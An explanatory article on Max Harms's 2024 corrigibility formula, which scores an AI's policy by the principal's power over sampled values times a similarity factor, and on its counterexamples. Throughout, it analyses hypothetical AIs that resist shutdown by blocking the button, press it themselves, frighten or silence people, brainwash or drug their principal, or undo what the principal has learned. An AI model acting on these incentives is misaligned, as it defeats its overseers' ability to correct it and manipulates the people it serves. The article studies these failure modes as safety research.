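# Scoring corrigibility by the principal's expected utility over sampled values: the 2024 formula and its counterexamples

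## What the formula was meant to measure

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI's disposition to help its principal understand, correct, redirect and shut it down. The principal is the person or group whose instructions and correction the AI should accept, such as the engineers who built it. In June 2024, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a formula to score this disposition. It samples many sets of values that the principal might hold and measures how much better the world goes, by those values, when the principal acts on them. Harms doubted the formula from the day he published it, and in November 2025 he reported that it rewards an AI for ruining the world.

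An agent is a system, such as a goldfish, that takes in information and acts in pursuit of something like goals. A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in every situation. A value function gives each outcome a number for how good it is according to someone, here usually from −100 to 100. The expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a 70% chance of 80 and a 30% chance of −50 have an expected value of 56 − 15 = 41. Theorists commonly treat an agent as rational if its policy has the highest expected value of those available to it. Saying that an AI "wants" paperclips is shorthand for saying that policies that lead to more paperclips have a higher expected value under its value function.

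### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) start from the observation that an agent can pursue almost any goal better if it stays around. An AI that maximises one value function, and learns that its programmers meant to give it another, has a reason to prevent the change, because the change looks bad by its current values. Making the AI unsure of its values does not remove this reason. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that maximises people's inner satisfaction, with programmers who trust that they can always tell it they are dissatisfied. The AI would gladly learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

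Soares and colleagues studied the difficulty using a three-step game. The AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again, knowing which they did. Soares and colleagues looked for a value function that would make the AI shut down when the button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause the press, build only helpers and successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its job well. They found none that met all these requirements.

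*3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility* (Harms, 2024) retells the game with an AI that earns a point per paperclip if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it earns 100 points for shutting down and loses 100 for carrying on. It also loses 100 if it destroys the button. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 paperclips and sees a 40% chance of a press. Leaving the button alone gives an expected score of 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 100 = 640 points. Encasing the button in concrete, which means making 50 fewer paperclips, gives 950. In general, if the AI gets N points when nobody presses and S points when somebody does, and the chance of a press is p, then blocking the button at a loss of c points gives a higher expected score whenever p × (N − S) is greater than c.

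Raising S to fix this creates the opposite problem. Harms keeps the 100 points for shutdown but scores paperclips by the share of the solar system's volume that they fill, so converting the whole Earth would earn far less than one point. The AI's best move is then to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues prove that below some level of S the AI will accept a loss to prevent a press, and above some level it will accept a loss to cause one. An AI that cannot reach the button might do harm so that its alarmed programmers press it. Harms points out that if a spoken order to stop replaces the button, the AI instead has reason to silence people or to frighten them.

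Penalizing the AI for cheating doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the AI already loses 100 points if it destroys the button, but it can avoid the penalty by covering the button in concrete. Soares and colleagues expected penalties in general to fail this way, because an AI that gains by deceiving its programmers will search for ways of changing their beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception. They thought any system that runs such a search is dangerous, even if the search finds nothing. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, which no sensible engineer would do. The problem also extends beyond one careless choice of scores. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button,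 even when they lose something by doing so.

### Equal payoffs

If the gap between N and S causes the trouble, one solution is to close it. The page *Utility indifference* traces this idea to a technical report by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Soares and colleagues worked it out for the three-step game. When somebody presses the button, the AI receives a correction that makes its expected score equal to what it would have expected without a press. If it expects to make 1,000 paperclips, it now expects 1,000 points whether or not anyone presses the button. Using the concrete would lose the AI 50 points and gain it nothing, and so would pressing the button itself.

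That removes the incentive in the example. But until the button is pressed, the AI now behaves exactly like a paperclip maximiser that believes nobody will ever press it. It will not give up a single paperclip to make sure that the machines it builds obey a shutdown order. It also has an incentive to make odd bets. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points from just watching the coin. Suppose it first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which gives the AI 10 points, and the correction gives it 10 points when the button is pressed too. The AI therefore builds the arm, because it then expects 10 points instead of 5.

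Harms's main, simpler complaint is that indifference covers only the button press and doesn't change the AI's other dealings with people. People can hinder a paperclip maximiser in many other ways, such as withholding steel or cutting off the electricity. If flattering its owners wins the AI the use of another steel mill and raises its expected output from 1,000 to 1,200, the correction for a press also rises to 1,200, so the AI keeps the whole gain whether or not the button is pressed. By the same reasoning, Harms expects an indifferent AI with a suitable weapon to kill everyone, whether or not there is a button. It also wouldn't repair a broken button or tell its principal something the principal needed to know.

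Harms came to see the 2015 approach as a misstep, though he grants that its mathematics is cleaner than his own. He suspects that the parts of corrigibility depend on one another, so working on shutdown alone is like growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together. The problem remained open after both attempts, and Hudson (2025) wrote that the existing literature did not specify a goal that was both corrigible and competitive with non-corrigible goals, then proposed his own construction.

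### Corrigibility as the only goal

In all these designs the AI has a job it cares about, and the designers try to add obedience on top. Harms proposed dropping the job. His plan, CAST ("corrigibility as singular target"), is to train an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, so that everything useful it does follows from what its principal asks. He argues that nearly any other goal would give the AI instrumental drives towards survival, resources and freedom from interference, which work against correction. Some goals oppose those drives. Harms gives the example of Sleepy-Bot, a superintelligence whose only goal is to deactivate itself, and which would probably do so without harming anyone. Sleepy-Bot would do no useful work, but Harms hoped that corrigibility would oppose the same drives and still leave an AI able to work.

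A corrigible AI asked to fetch coffee would first check that its principal wants it hot and black and that nobody will mind the cup being moved. It would also build a bioweapon on request, after checking repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences. Harms thinks such misuse is probably the plan's greatest flaw. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025) applies the same plan to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products.

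Under Harms's English definition, a corrigible AI "robustly acts to empower the principal to freely fix flaws" in the AI itself and in what it does, without creating problems that the principal did not foresee. A flaw is something that an agent judges, by its own values, to be worse than some alternative, as Bob judges the mess on his carpet. "Robustly" means that the AI goes on behaving well when damaged or mistaken. Harms compares this to a factory for spacecraft parts, which should slow down or stop when something breaks and never ship defective parts. "Freely" rules out an AI that lets its principal make every decision after quietly arranging what the decisions will be.

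### A score written by hand

Harms first turned this into a points system for the shutdown game. The AI starts at 0. It gains 50 if the principal exists and can give orders that reflect their preferences, gains 100 if it follows the principal's orders, including an order to shut down, and loses 200 if it manipulates the principal, which includes disabling or killing them. Paperclips score no points. The AI makes them because the principal has told it to.

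| What the AI does | Principal can give orders | Order followed | Manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes paperclips as ordered and protects the principal | 50 | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| Shuts down though nobody asked | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Frightens the principal out of stopping it, and makes paperclips | at most 50 | 100 | −200 | at most −50 |
| Kills the principal and makes paperclips | 0 | 100 | −200 | −100 |
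| Shuts down when told to | 50 | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| Ignores the order to shut down | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

This AI would rather keep working than stop unasked, and would rather stop than manipulate, so it is not indifferent to shutdown. It stops when told to. Harms claimed that it would be reliably open to shutdown if it had the concepts in the list and understood them correctly.

The proviso matters most. Suppose that steering the principal's thinking would raise the AI's chance of carrying out an order from 50% to 100%, and that the AI sees only a 20% chance that the steering counts as manipulation. Acting without steering is worth 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 points, while steering is worth 50 + 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 110. The toaster objection applies here too, although less strongly, because the AI no longer has a private stake in paperclips, only the 100 points for obedience. Reading the penalty strictly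 doesn't help. Harms notes that nearly any action has some tiny chance of changing what a person values, and if every such chance counts, the AI loses 200 points whatever it does. "Followed" is also loose, because an AI can carry out the wording of an order and defeat its purpose. Harms wanted a quantity that comes in degrees and rests on something firmer than the AI's understanding of "manipulate" and "follow".

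### Power, and its opposite

The formula draws on the idea of power. In this sense, a person has power over some part of the world when their values shape it through what they do. A farmer who wants rain and gets it has no power over the weather, because the rain would have fallen whatever the farmer did. A woman who does not care about her wallpaper still has power over it if, had she cared, her choice would have ended up on the wall. The formula therefore considers values the principal might have held as well as the ones they hold.

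Manipulation then looks like the reverse of empowerment. Harms pictures a person walking around a grid and planting flags wherever they like, with a robot on the same grid. A ban on violence will not keep the robot out of the way, since the person might want any square next. The robot has to guess where the person is heading and move. A false belief can block someone in the same way, and so can true sentences chosen to lead the listener to a false conclusion or to keep some thought out of mind. Manipulating someone can even leave them better off, just as empowering someone may let them choose badly, so neither depends on how pleased the person ends up. Harms even suggested that manipulation, as he used the word, simply means disempowerment, in which case a measure of power would also measure manipulation. But he also saw that a manipulator can change what a person wants, which blocking a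 path does not do.

Harms published this reasoning on the AI Alignment Forum on 9 June 2024. The mathematics followed that month in "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility", the second half of the same work. The "faux" refers to faults that Harms already saw. Among other things, the formula could discourage an AI from helping people to improve their values, and it contained nothing to make an AI behave safely when its picture of the world was wrong. In *0. CAST*, the overview of the series, he wrote that the measure "almost certainly doesn't actually capture" what he meant by corrigibility, but claimed that it gave a better solution to the shutdown game than any he had seen.

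The 2024 list did not include the flaw Harms reported in November 2025, that the formula rewards ruining the world. He found it while working through a toy problem at another forum member's request. He wrote that none of the researchers who had read the series seemed to have noticed it, and that he knew of no colleague at MIRI who had seriously vetted the mathematics. He then added warnings to the 2024 posts, so the one with "faux" in its title now gives his 2025 verdict before his original doubts.

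## A queen ordering dinner: how power is calculated

To express power as a number, Harms first drew a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect's probability depends on its causes. The net has four parts. The environment is whatever comes before a person's values, such as genes, upbringing or brainwashing, and it includes the AI and its policy. The values are a value function. The actions are what the person deliberately does. The domain is the part of the world that the person's values are about, such as their diet or whether Bob likes them.

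The environment affects the other three parts. Values affect actions, and actions affect the domain. Values also affect the domain directly, because people reveal their values without meaning to. For example, a cook can tell that someone dislikes broccoli if their face falls when they see it. Most of the formula's odd-looking features are there because of this direct effect.

Harms also assumed that nothing in the environment can fully determine a person's values. Brainwashing might make a love of broccoli very likely, but every other set of values would still have some chance. Likewise, a person with any given values has some chance of taking any action, including doing nothing. So in any environment it makes sense to ask how things would go if the person wanted something else, or asked for something they didn't want.

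### Reading the formula

Local power is a number for one environment and one set of values. Harms defines it as the difference between two expected values:

```
localPower(x, v) =
    E[ v(d) ]     with  v′ ~ Q,   a  ~ P(A | x, v),    d  ~ P(D | x, v′, a)
  − E[ v(d′) ]    with  v′ ~ Q,   a′ ~ P(A | x, v′),   d′ ~ P(D | x, v′, a′)
```

Here x is the environment and v is a set of values. A second set of values, v′ (read "v prime"), is drawn at random from Q, the fixed distribution in which simpler value functions are more likely. The wavy line means "drawn at random from" and the upright bar means "given", so a ~ P(A | x, v) means that the action a is drawn using the probabilities P assigns to the actions of a person with values v in environment x. P represents beliefs about how the world works, either ours or the AI's. The outcome d belongs to the domain D, and v(d) is the number that the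 values v assign to it. E is the expected value over all the draws.

In the first line, a person with values v chooses what to do. The world then responds to that action as if the person had the random values v′, and the result is scored according to v. The second line, the baseline term, differs only in that a person with the random values v′ chooses the action.

| | First half | Baseline term |
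|---|---|---|
| Values behind the action | v | v′ |
| Inner values that the world can respond to directly | v′ | v′ |
| Values that score the outcome | v | v |

The columns differ only in who chose the action, so subtracting one from the other leaves the part of the result that is due to acting on v.

### Alice's dinner

Harms's example is a queen called Alice, and the domain is her diet. Of the three possible dishes, she values broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80. Instead of a real simplicity weighting, Harms uses a toy Q that gives each dish a whole-number value from −100 to 100, with every number equally likely. Alice orders her favourite dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her incompetent servants bring the dish she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. They ignore her face, so for now only her order affects what arrives.

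If she orders pizza, the expected value of her dinner is 0.7 × 80 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × (−50) = 50. The same sum for each order gives the first half of the formula:

| Alice orders | Chance | Expected value of what arrives | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.90 | 50 | 45 |
| Cake | 0.05 | 11.5 | 0.575 |
| Broccoli | 0.05 | −21.5 | −1.075 |
| Total | 1 | | 44.5 |

For the baseline term, someone with randomly drawn values places the order, but the meal is still scored by Alice's values. Each dish is equally likely to be a random person's favourite, and the servants treat all dishes alike, so each dish arrives a third of the time. The average score is (80 + 10 − 50) ÷ 3, or about 13.3. Alice's local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31, which is just over 15% of the 200-point range from −100 to 100.

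With perfect servants, who always bring what she orders, the first half rises to 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 70. The baseline term stays at 13.3, so her local power rises to about 57. Alice still loses some power because she orders the wrong thing one time in ten. If she never did, the first half would be 80 and her local power about 67. Even with the incompetent servants, her local power would be 50 − 13.3, about 37, if she always ordered pizza. An AI therefore gets credit under the formula for helping people say what they want as well as for doing what they say.

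In this example, local power is the product of two numbers. The first is how much more likely the favourite is to arrive than either of the other dishes. With the incompetent servants, pizza arrives 64.5% of the time and each other dish 17.75% of the time, a gap of 0.4675. The second is how far the favourite's value exceeds Alice's average for the three dishes, which is 80 − 13.3, or 66.7. Their product is again 31. A queen who valued every dish at 50 would have no local power however good her servants were, because she would not care which dish arrived.

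Local power can also be negative. Suppose the servants are spiteful and always bring one of the two dishes that Alice did not order, picking between them at random. If she orders in her usual way, pizza arrives only 5% of the time, her expected value is −15 and her local power is about −28. If somebody tells her what the servants are doing, she starts ordering her least favourite dish 90% of the time and each other dish 5% of the time, and her expected value rises to 40.25. Other people in her position would do the same with their own least favourite dishes, so the baseline term stays at 13.3 and her local power becomes about 27. Telling Alice the truth raises her local power by about 55 points without changing how the servants behave, and a lie can lower it, because the formula uses the actions she would really take in that environment, and those depend on what she believes.

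### Servants who ignore the order

Now suppose Alice's servants are perfect mind-readers. They work out her favourite dish from her body language and bring it whatever she orders. She eats pizza every night, and by her own values her dinners could hardly be better. If she ordered broccoli one evening, for her health or just to see what would happen, the servants would still bring pizza. Harms wanted this to count as no power at all, because her orders make no difference.

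In an earlier version, Harms measured local power by comparing what happens when Alice acts on her values with what happens when she does nothing. This comparison fails with the mind-readers. Suppose they start work as soon as Alice does anything at all, and the kitchen sends up a random dish if she does nothing. Acting is then worth 80 and doing nothing is worth 13.3, a difference of about 67. With perfectly obedient servants the difference would be only 70 − 13.3, or about 57, so an AI maximizing this score would learn to ignore what Alice said and act on what it guessed she wanted. Comparing with doing nothing shows only that the world responds when Alice acts, which would also be true if she pressed an on-switch. Harms therefore compared her action with the actions she would have taken if she had wanted other things.

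That change alone doesn't catch the mind-readers. If the world in the first half could respond to Alice's real values, they would see her face and bring pizza, which she values at 80. In the baseline term they would see a random person's face and bring that person's favourite, which Alice values at 13.3 on average, so the difference would again be 67. Harms therefore made the world respond to the random values v′ in both halves. Mind-readers now see somebody else's tastes in Alice's face and bring what that person would like in both halves, so her local power is 13.3 − 13.3 = 0. The change doesn't lower the score for obedient servants, since they never look at her face.

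Harms asked whether the world would still look good if this good action had been a mistake. Ordering pizza is a mistake for someone who inwardly prefers broccoli. If pizza arrives anyway, the servants are responding to the order. Partial obedience also earns a partial score. If the servants obey half the time and read Alice's face half the time, the first term of the formula is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 13.3, or about 41.7. Alice's local power is then about 28, half of what full obedience gives her.

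The formula can favor servants who give Alice a lower expected value. Alice orders the wrong dish one time in ten, and servants who overruled her whenever her face disagreed with her words would raise her expected value from 70 to 80. They would also reduce her local power to 0, because the first half of the formula pairs her order with a randomly chosen face, and servants who always side with the face behave just like the mind-readers. The formula favors servants who ask whether she is sure and then do as she says. If asking reduces her errors to 1% for each wrong dish, her expected value is 78 and her local power is about 65. This result agrees with Harms's coffee example.

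The calculation also holds the environment x fixed, to block a misleading inference. Harms imagines an AI that uses one random number both to choose its goal and to set what the human wants. In Alice's palace, the AI might roll a die each afternoon, use the result to make her crave one of the three dishes, and then serve that dish. Someone who didn't know the roll could infer it from her cravings and conclude that she gets what she wants every night. But if the roll is fixed at pizza, pizza arrives whatever she wants or says. Both halves of the formula then equal 80, so her local power is 0.

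### From local power to power

The numbers so far are for Alice with one set of tastes. Harms defines power as the average of local power over value functions v drawn from Q, which covers every set of values she might have had. That is why the woman with the wallpaper counts as having power. Harms fixed Q in advance so that an AI cannot raise the score by making people more likely to want one thing than another.

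For a random person in the toy example, the favourite of three dishes is worth a little over 50 on average and the average dish is worth 0. With the incompetent servants, power is therefore about 0.4675 × 50, or 23. With perfect servants it is about 43. Alice's figures of 31 and 57 are higher because her liking for pizza is unusually strong. Power doesn't depend on her particular tastes, only on her situation as a queen with these servants.

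The baseline term was 13.3 for Alice, but its average over Q is 0 whatever the kitchen serves, because a person with values drawn from Q is as likely to love a dish as to hate it. This toy Q is unusually neutral. If most value functions in Q assigned a low value to the same outcome, the average baseline term would depend on how often the AI brought that outcome about.

Averaging makes sense only if one person's numbers mean the same as another's, so every value function has to fit between −100 and 100. Without a limit, the value functions with the largest numbers would dominate the average. Suppose half of the possible Alices rated their dinners up to 100 and the other half rated theirs up to 1,000,000. With equally good service, the second group would have about 10,000 times the local power of the first, and an AI would gain almost nothing by serving the first group. Harms also saw other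 problems with unbounded values.

Harms did not stretch every value function to fill the scale, with each person's favourite dish at 100 and their least favourite at −100, because, he pointed out, that would assume the domain contains everything the person cares about. Someone who hardly minds what they eat might value the three dishes at 1, 0 and −1. With perfect servants and Alice's habit of slipping, their local power over their diet is 0.85 points. Stretching the scale would raise it to 85, the same as for someone to whom the choice of dinner was the best or worst thing that could happen. Harms wanted to measure power over one part of life at a time, which requires letting some parts matter less than others. The drawback is that whoever writes the value functions must decide how much a dinner matters compared with everything else.

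### Could the AI make everyone order pizza?

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online companion to the MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes three ways in which an AI that learns its preferences from people can go wrong. The AI might remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences. It might manipulate people, or its own observations of them, so that they state preferences that are easy to satisfy. Or it might predict what it will eventually learn and ignore people who try to tell it that they made a mistake. The MIRI researchers later wished they had named the shutdown problem after preference learning instead.

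Towards_Keeperhood, the forum member whose request later led Harms to the 2025 flaw, quoted that list and used Alice to explain the second danger to Harms. Because some orders are easier to fill than others, an AI rewarded for the principal's power might get Alice to order pizza every time without changing her values.

The worry about manipulation is justified for a simpler score, the share of orders filled correctly. Suppose the kitchen always gets pizza right, but sends pizza 60% of the time when someone orders cake or broccoli. If people order the three dishes equally often, the kitchen fills 60% of orders correctly. An AI scored this way could raise its score to 100% by making sure that everyone ordered pizza. In the hand-written points system, only the penalty for manipulation could count against this.

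Harms replied that with his formula the forced order leaves the principal with a power of exactly 0. The first half of the formula uses an action based on Alice's values, and the baseline term uses one based on random values, but here both actions are "Pizza, please!" The kitchen and the values used to score the result are also the same in both halves, so the two expected values are equal. If the kitchen is perfect, Alice gets 80 − 80 = 0. With the incompetent servants, she gets 50 − 50 = 0. A queen who hates pizza and values it at −50 gets −50 − (−50) = 0, so the formula treats her and a pizza lover as equally powerless. In the kitchen that is good only at pizza, people who order freely have a power of about 17, which an AI that forced the order would reduce to 0.

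When the servants respond only to orders, power can also be written as a sum of covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together. Each possible order contributes the covariance, across the values in Q, between how likely a person is to place it and how much that person likes what it brings. If everybody places the same order, the likelihood of placing it doesn't vary, so power is 0. This result depends on the baseline term, and the version without that term, which Harms considered in 2025, does not guarantee a power of 0. Strictly, a completely forced order also breaks Harms's assumption that every action keeps a tiny chance of being taken. If that chance remains, power is tiny but not quite 0.

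Towards_Keeperhood accepted the answer for a single round of ordering and then considered several rounds. But the answer covers total control of what the principal says, and real pressure is usually partial. Harms had suggested a much broader claim in 2024, without giving a proof. He suspected one could prove that any pressure on the principal's action reduces the principal's power if it comes from the AI or the rest of the environment and not from the principal's values.

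Suppose the AI makes some fraction n of people say "pizza" whatever they want, leaves everyone else alone and doesn't change how the kitchen responds. The forced orders add the same amount to both halves of the formula and cancel, which leaves 1 − n times the original power. With perfect servants, forcing a fifth of the orders lowers power from about 43 to about 34. A little pressure raises power only if a lot would too, and any pressure lowers power that starts out positive.

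The condition that power starts out positive matters, however. With the spiteful servants and nobody to warn her, the queen's power averages about −21, and forcing every order to be pizza would raise it to 0. The conjecture as Harms worded it is therefore false for a person whose orders already work against them. An AI in that palace would score higher still by telling the queen about the servants, which raises her power to about 21, but an AI that could not tell her would have a reason to control what she orders.

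Pressure that depends on a person's values is harder to deal with. A device might read Alice's tastes from her body language and move her lips so that she always orders her favourite dish. Her orders would then follow her values perfectly, and with obedient servants the queen's power would rise from about 43 to a little over 50, just as it would if she had learned to speak more carefully. Harms could answer that his diagram counts only deliberate actions, and that this movement of her lips is not one. That answer would not apply to a device that acted on her decision instead. Servants who read Alice's face and serve her without waiting for an order leave her with a power of 0. If they also make her give the matching order and then obey it, the score is close to the highest the kitchen allows, though she has no more say over her dinner than before.

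## An AI that changes what its principal wants

Even if an AI gains nothing by dictating Alice's orders, it could still change her tastes and then let her order freely. If it made her love pizza, she would ask for pizza and the servants would bring it. To address this, Harms first specified where the formula's possible values come from, because the most natural choice rewards an AI for tampering with people's values. He then added a factor that lowers the score when the AI's policy changes what the principal is likely to want.

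### Where the possible values come from

The beliefs in P include beliefs about what Alice probably wants. Drawing the random values from P too would make the formula compare Alice with people she might realistically have been, but Harms saw that it would also give an AI a reason to make people's values more random.

A smaller kitchen that serves only pizza and cake shows why. Everyone values one dish at 50 and the other at −50, people always order their favourite, and the servants always obey. If Alice is equally likely to love either dish, her own order is worth 50 to her. A random person's order is worth 0 to her on average, because half the time it brings the dish she hates. Her power is therefore 50.

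Now suppose she is 90% likely to love pizza. If she does, her order is still worth 50, but a random person's order is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40, so her local power is only 10. If she loves cake, a random person's order is worth −40, so her local power is 50 − (−40) = 90. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18. The servants are as obedient as before, and her power has fallen by almost two-thirds only because her tastes are easier to predict.

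| Chance that Alice loves pizza | Power, drawing values from P | Power, drawing values from a fixed 50/50 Q |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 32 | 50 |
| 90% | 18 | 50 |
| Almost 100% | Almost 0 | 50 |

If P assigns probability 1 to a single set of values for Alice, both halves of the formula use the same values and her power is exactly 0. Harms called this view fatalistic. Once no other values are possible, the formula no longer treats her choices as an effect of her values.

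An AI maximizing this version of power could raise it from 18 to 50, without improving the kitchen, by making Alice as likely to love cake as pizza. The incentive reverses when orders work against the person who gives them. If the servants always bring the dish Alice did not order, her power is −50 when her tastes are evenly split and 0 when they are certain, so an AI would gain by making her tastes certain.

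Harms solved this by drawing the values from Q, which the AI cannot alter. Any distribution fixed in advance would have removed the incentive, and he called his choice of a simplicity weighting "somewhat arbitrary". He couldn't make all value functions equally likely, as they were in the toy example, because there are usually infinitely many.

His wording, that a value function's probability should be inversely proportional to its complexity, also needs loosening. Even with only one value function at each level of complexity, the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on grows without limit, so the shares can't be scaled into probabilities. Halving the share at each level would work in that case, but somebody then has to decide how steeply the probabilities should fall and which language to measure complexity in. A love of pizza has a short description in English and a very long one in a language that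 has words only for atoms.

These choices affect what the AI does. Suppose it can make either Alice's cooks or her decorators obedient, but not both. Each value function in Q depends only on dinner or only on wallpaper, and assigns 50 to the preferred option and −50 to the other. If Q puts 60% probability on the dinner functions and 40% on the wallpaper functions, obedient cooks add 30 points of power and obedient decorators add 20. The AI chooses the cooks even if it knows that Alice cares only about wallpaper. Others have suggested several repairs, including learning the distribution from people's usual goals, which would reduce this problem.

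### What the AI adds to the principal's power

Power describes a situation, and Harms needed a score for the AI's policy. He defined empowerment as the principal's expected power under that policy minus their expected power under the null policy:

```
empowerment(π) = E[ power(x) ]    with  x  ~ P(X | π)
               − E[ power(x′) ]   with  x′ ~ P(X | π₀)
```

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the null policy and X is the environment. Harms pretended that the policy comes before everything else in the environment. The AI can still react to events, because a policy can include reactions, such as a doctor's rule to give a certain treatment for a certain symptom.

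With the three-dish menu and the incompetent servants, Alice's power is about 23. If the AI trains the servants perfectly, her power rises to about 43, so the policy's empowerment is about 20. If the training has a 75% chance of working, her expected power is 0.75 × 43 + 0.25 × 23 = 38, and the policy's empowerment is 15.

Drawing the values from Q removes one motive for an AI to brainwash its principal. In a forum comment, Harms noted that an AI trained to help its principal get what they want might manipulate them, perhaps physically, into wanting something easy to supply, such as paperclips. An AI trained to empower its principal isn't rewarded for this, because the principal's power doesn't depend on which values they really have.

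For the same reason, empowerment doesn't discourage brainwashing. Suppose the AI has trained the servants and can also give Alice a drug that stops her from ever ordering the wrong dish. Her power would rise from about 43 to a little over 50, and the policy's empowerment from about 20 to about 27. The drug also replaces her tastes with different ones, but that change doesn't affect her power, so an AI maximizing empowerment would give her the drug. Harms called manipulation the thorniest issue for understanding corrigibility, partly because it is unclear whom an AI is empowering when its own actions created the person who ends up with the power.

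### Measuring a change in values

To discourage such changes, Harms compared two probability distributions over the principal's values, one under the AI's policy and one under the null policy. Both come from P and not from Q, since the aim is to protect the values that the principal is really likely to have. The similarity factor, written sim, is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Harms's example of a suitable function uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

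```
D   = sum over all v of   p(v) × ln( p(v) / p₀(v) )
sim = exp(−D)
```

For each set of values v, p(v) is its probability under the AI's policy and p₀(v) is its probability under the null policy. The formula for D divides p(v) by p₀(v), takes the natural logarithm, multiplies by p(v) and adds up the results over every v. When the two distributions match, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so D is 0 and sim is 1. Harms assumed that every set of values always has a nonzero probability, so sim never reaches 0.

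Harms gave no numerical example, but his function is easy to apply. Suppose a principal might hold either of two views, such as that eating meat is fine or that it is wrong. Each is equally likely under the null policy, and the AI's policy makes the chances 80% and 20%. Then D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19, and sim is about 0.82.

Converting the principal completely to one view gives a similarity factor of 0.5. In general, if an AI makes one set of values practically certain, the factor equals the chance that the principal would have held those values anyway. Converting someone to a view they had a 90% chance of holding therefore lowers the score by only a tenth. But the factors for unrelated values multiply. An AI that moves the principal from 50/50 to 80/20 on ten separate questions has a factor of about 0.82 for each question and about 0.15 overall.

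The similarity factor also doesn't detect some changes of mind, because it compares probabilities and doesn't track a particular person. Suppose the principal is equally likely to hold either view about meat, and the AI always reverses the view it finds. Each view is still equally likely afterward, so the factor is 1, even though the AI has changed the principal's mind in every case.

Harms first used the factor in a measure of manipulation:

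```
manipulation(π) = ( 1 + max(0, −empowerment(π)) ) / sim − 1
```

The term max(0, −empowerment) is the amount of power the principal loses, or 0 if they lose none. Applied to the shift from 50/50 to 80/20, the measure gives these results:

| Empowerment | Similarity factor | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| −5 | 1 | 5 |
| −5 | 0.82 | 6.3 |

Taking power from someone counts as manipulation here even if their values stay the same, which fits Harms's earlier suggestion that manipulation is disempowerment. Giving them power doesn't cancel out a change in their values. But the relative weight of power and the change in values depends on the scale of the value functions. If values ran from −1 to 1 instead of −100 to 100, the loss of 5 points would become 0.05, and it would count for less than the change in values instead of more than 20 times as much.

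### Empowerment times similarity

Harms had meant this measure to trigger the 200-point penalty in his hand-written points system. Because nearly any action would have set the penalty off, he dropped the points and thresholds and proposed a single score:

```
corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) )
```

He preferred a product to a sum because he didn't know how to weigh the two parts against each other. He asked how much value modification 15 units of empowerment are worth, and what the units are. With a product, the score is high only if both parts are high. Multiplying the value functions by ten also multiplies every policy's score by ten, so their ranking stays the same. With a sum, the weight would have to be reset to keep the same ranking.

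Because the score multiplies empowerment by similarity, a large enough gain in empowerment can still outweigh a change in what the principal wants. The AI will accept a similarity factor of 0.82 whenever doing so raises empowerment by more than about 21%. Suppose the drug moves Alice from 50/50 to 80/20 between two sets of tastes, which gives a factor of 0.82. Training the servants and leaving her alone scores 20 × 1 = 20, while training the servants and drugging her scores 27 × 0.82, or about 22, so the AI would give her the drug. It would refuse only if the drug brought the factor below about 0.74.

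The product also gives odd results when empowerment is negative. A policy that takes 10 points of power from the principal and leaves their values alone scores −10, while one that also lowers the similarity factor to 0.1 scores higher, at −1. This doesn't matter while the AI can choose the null policy, which always scores 0. But if the AI had only harmful options, it would score higher by changing the principal's values as well.

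Bayesian Investor's *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) sums up the equation as empowerment times low impact, which fits only if "impact" means impact on the principal's values. The post also suggests that a corrigible AI should keep to a local scope. If its user would prefer that people in another country not die of malaria, the AI should be cautious about concluding that the user wants it to act on that preference. The similarity factor discourages an unrequested campaign against malaria only if the campaign changes what the user values. Otherwise, any restraint has to come from the empowerment factor, which falls if the AI settles a matter before the user can decide it.

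### Teachers and propagandists

Harms listed some of the factor's faults when he introduced it. The factor compares only where the principal's values end up, so it does not depend on how they got there. A course in the history of philosophy that moves a student from 50/50 to 80/20 on eating meat has the same factor, 0.82, as hypnosis with the same result. Harms considered this too restrictive because it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection.

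The formula might even lead the AI to undo what people have learned. Suppose an AI with an empowerment of 20 has fetched its principal a book that moved them from 50/50 to 80/20. Leaving the principal alone now scores about 16.5. If the AI brainwashes the principal back to 50/50, the distributions match again and the score returns to 20, with no penalty for the brainwashing itself.

A commenter on Harms's post pointed out that the factor also penalizes an AI for defending its principal against other people. Suppose a propagandist would move the principal from 50/50 to 90/10 if the AI did nothing. The null-policy baseline then includes the effect of the propaganda, so an AI that lets it happen has a similarity factor of 1. If the AI blocks the propaganda and the principal stays at 50/50, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and the factor is 0.60. Blocking the propaganda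 would have to raise empowerment by two-thirds to match the score for letting it happen.

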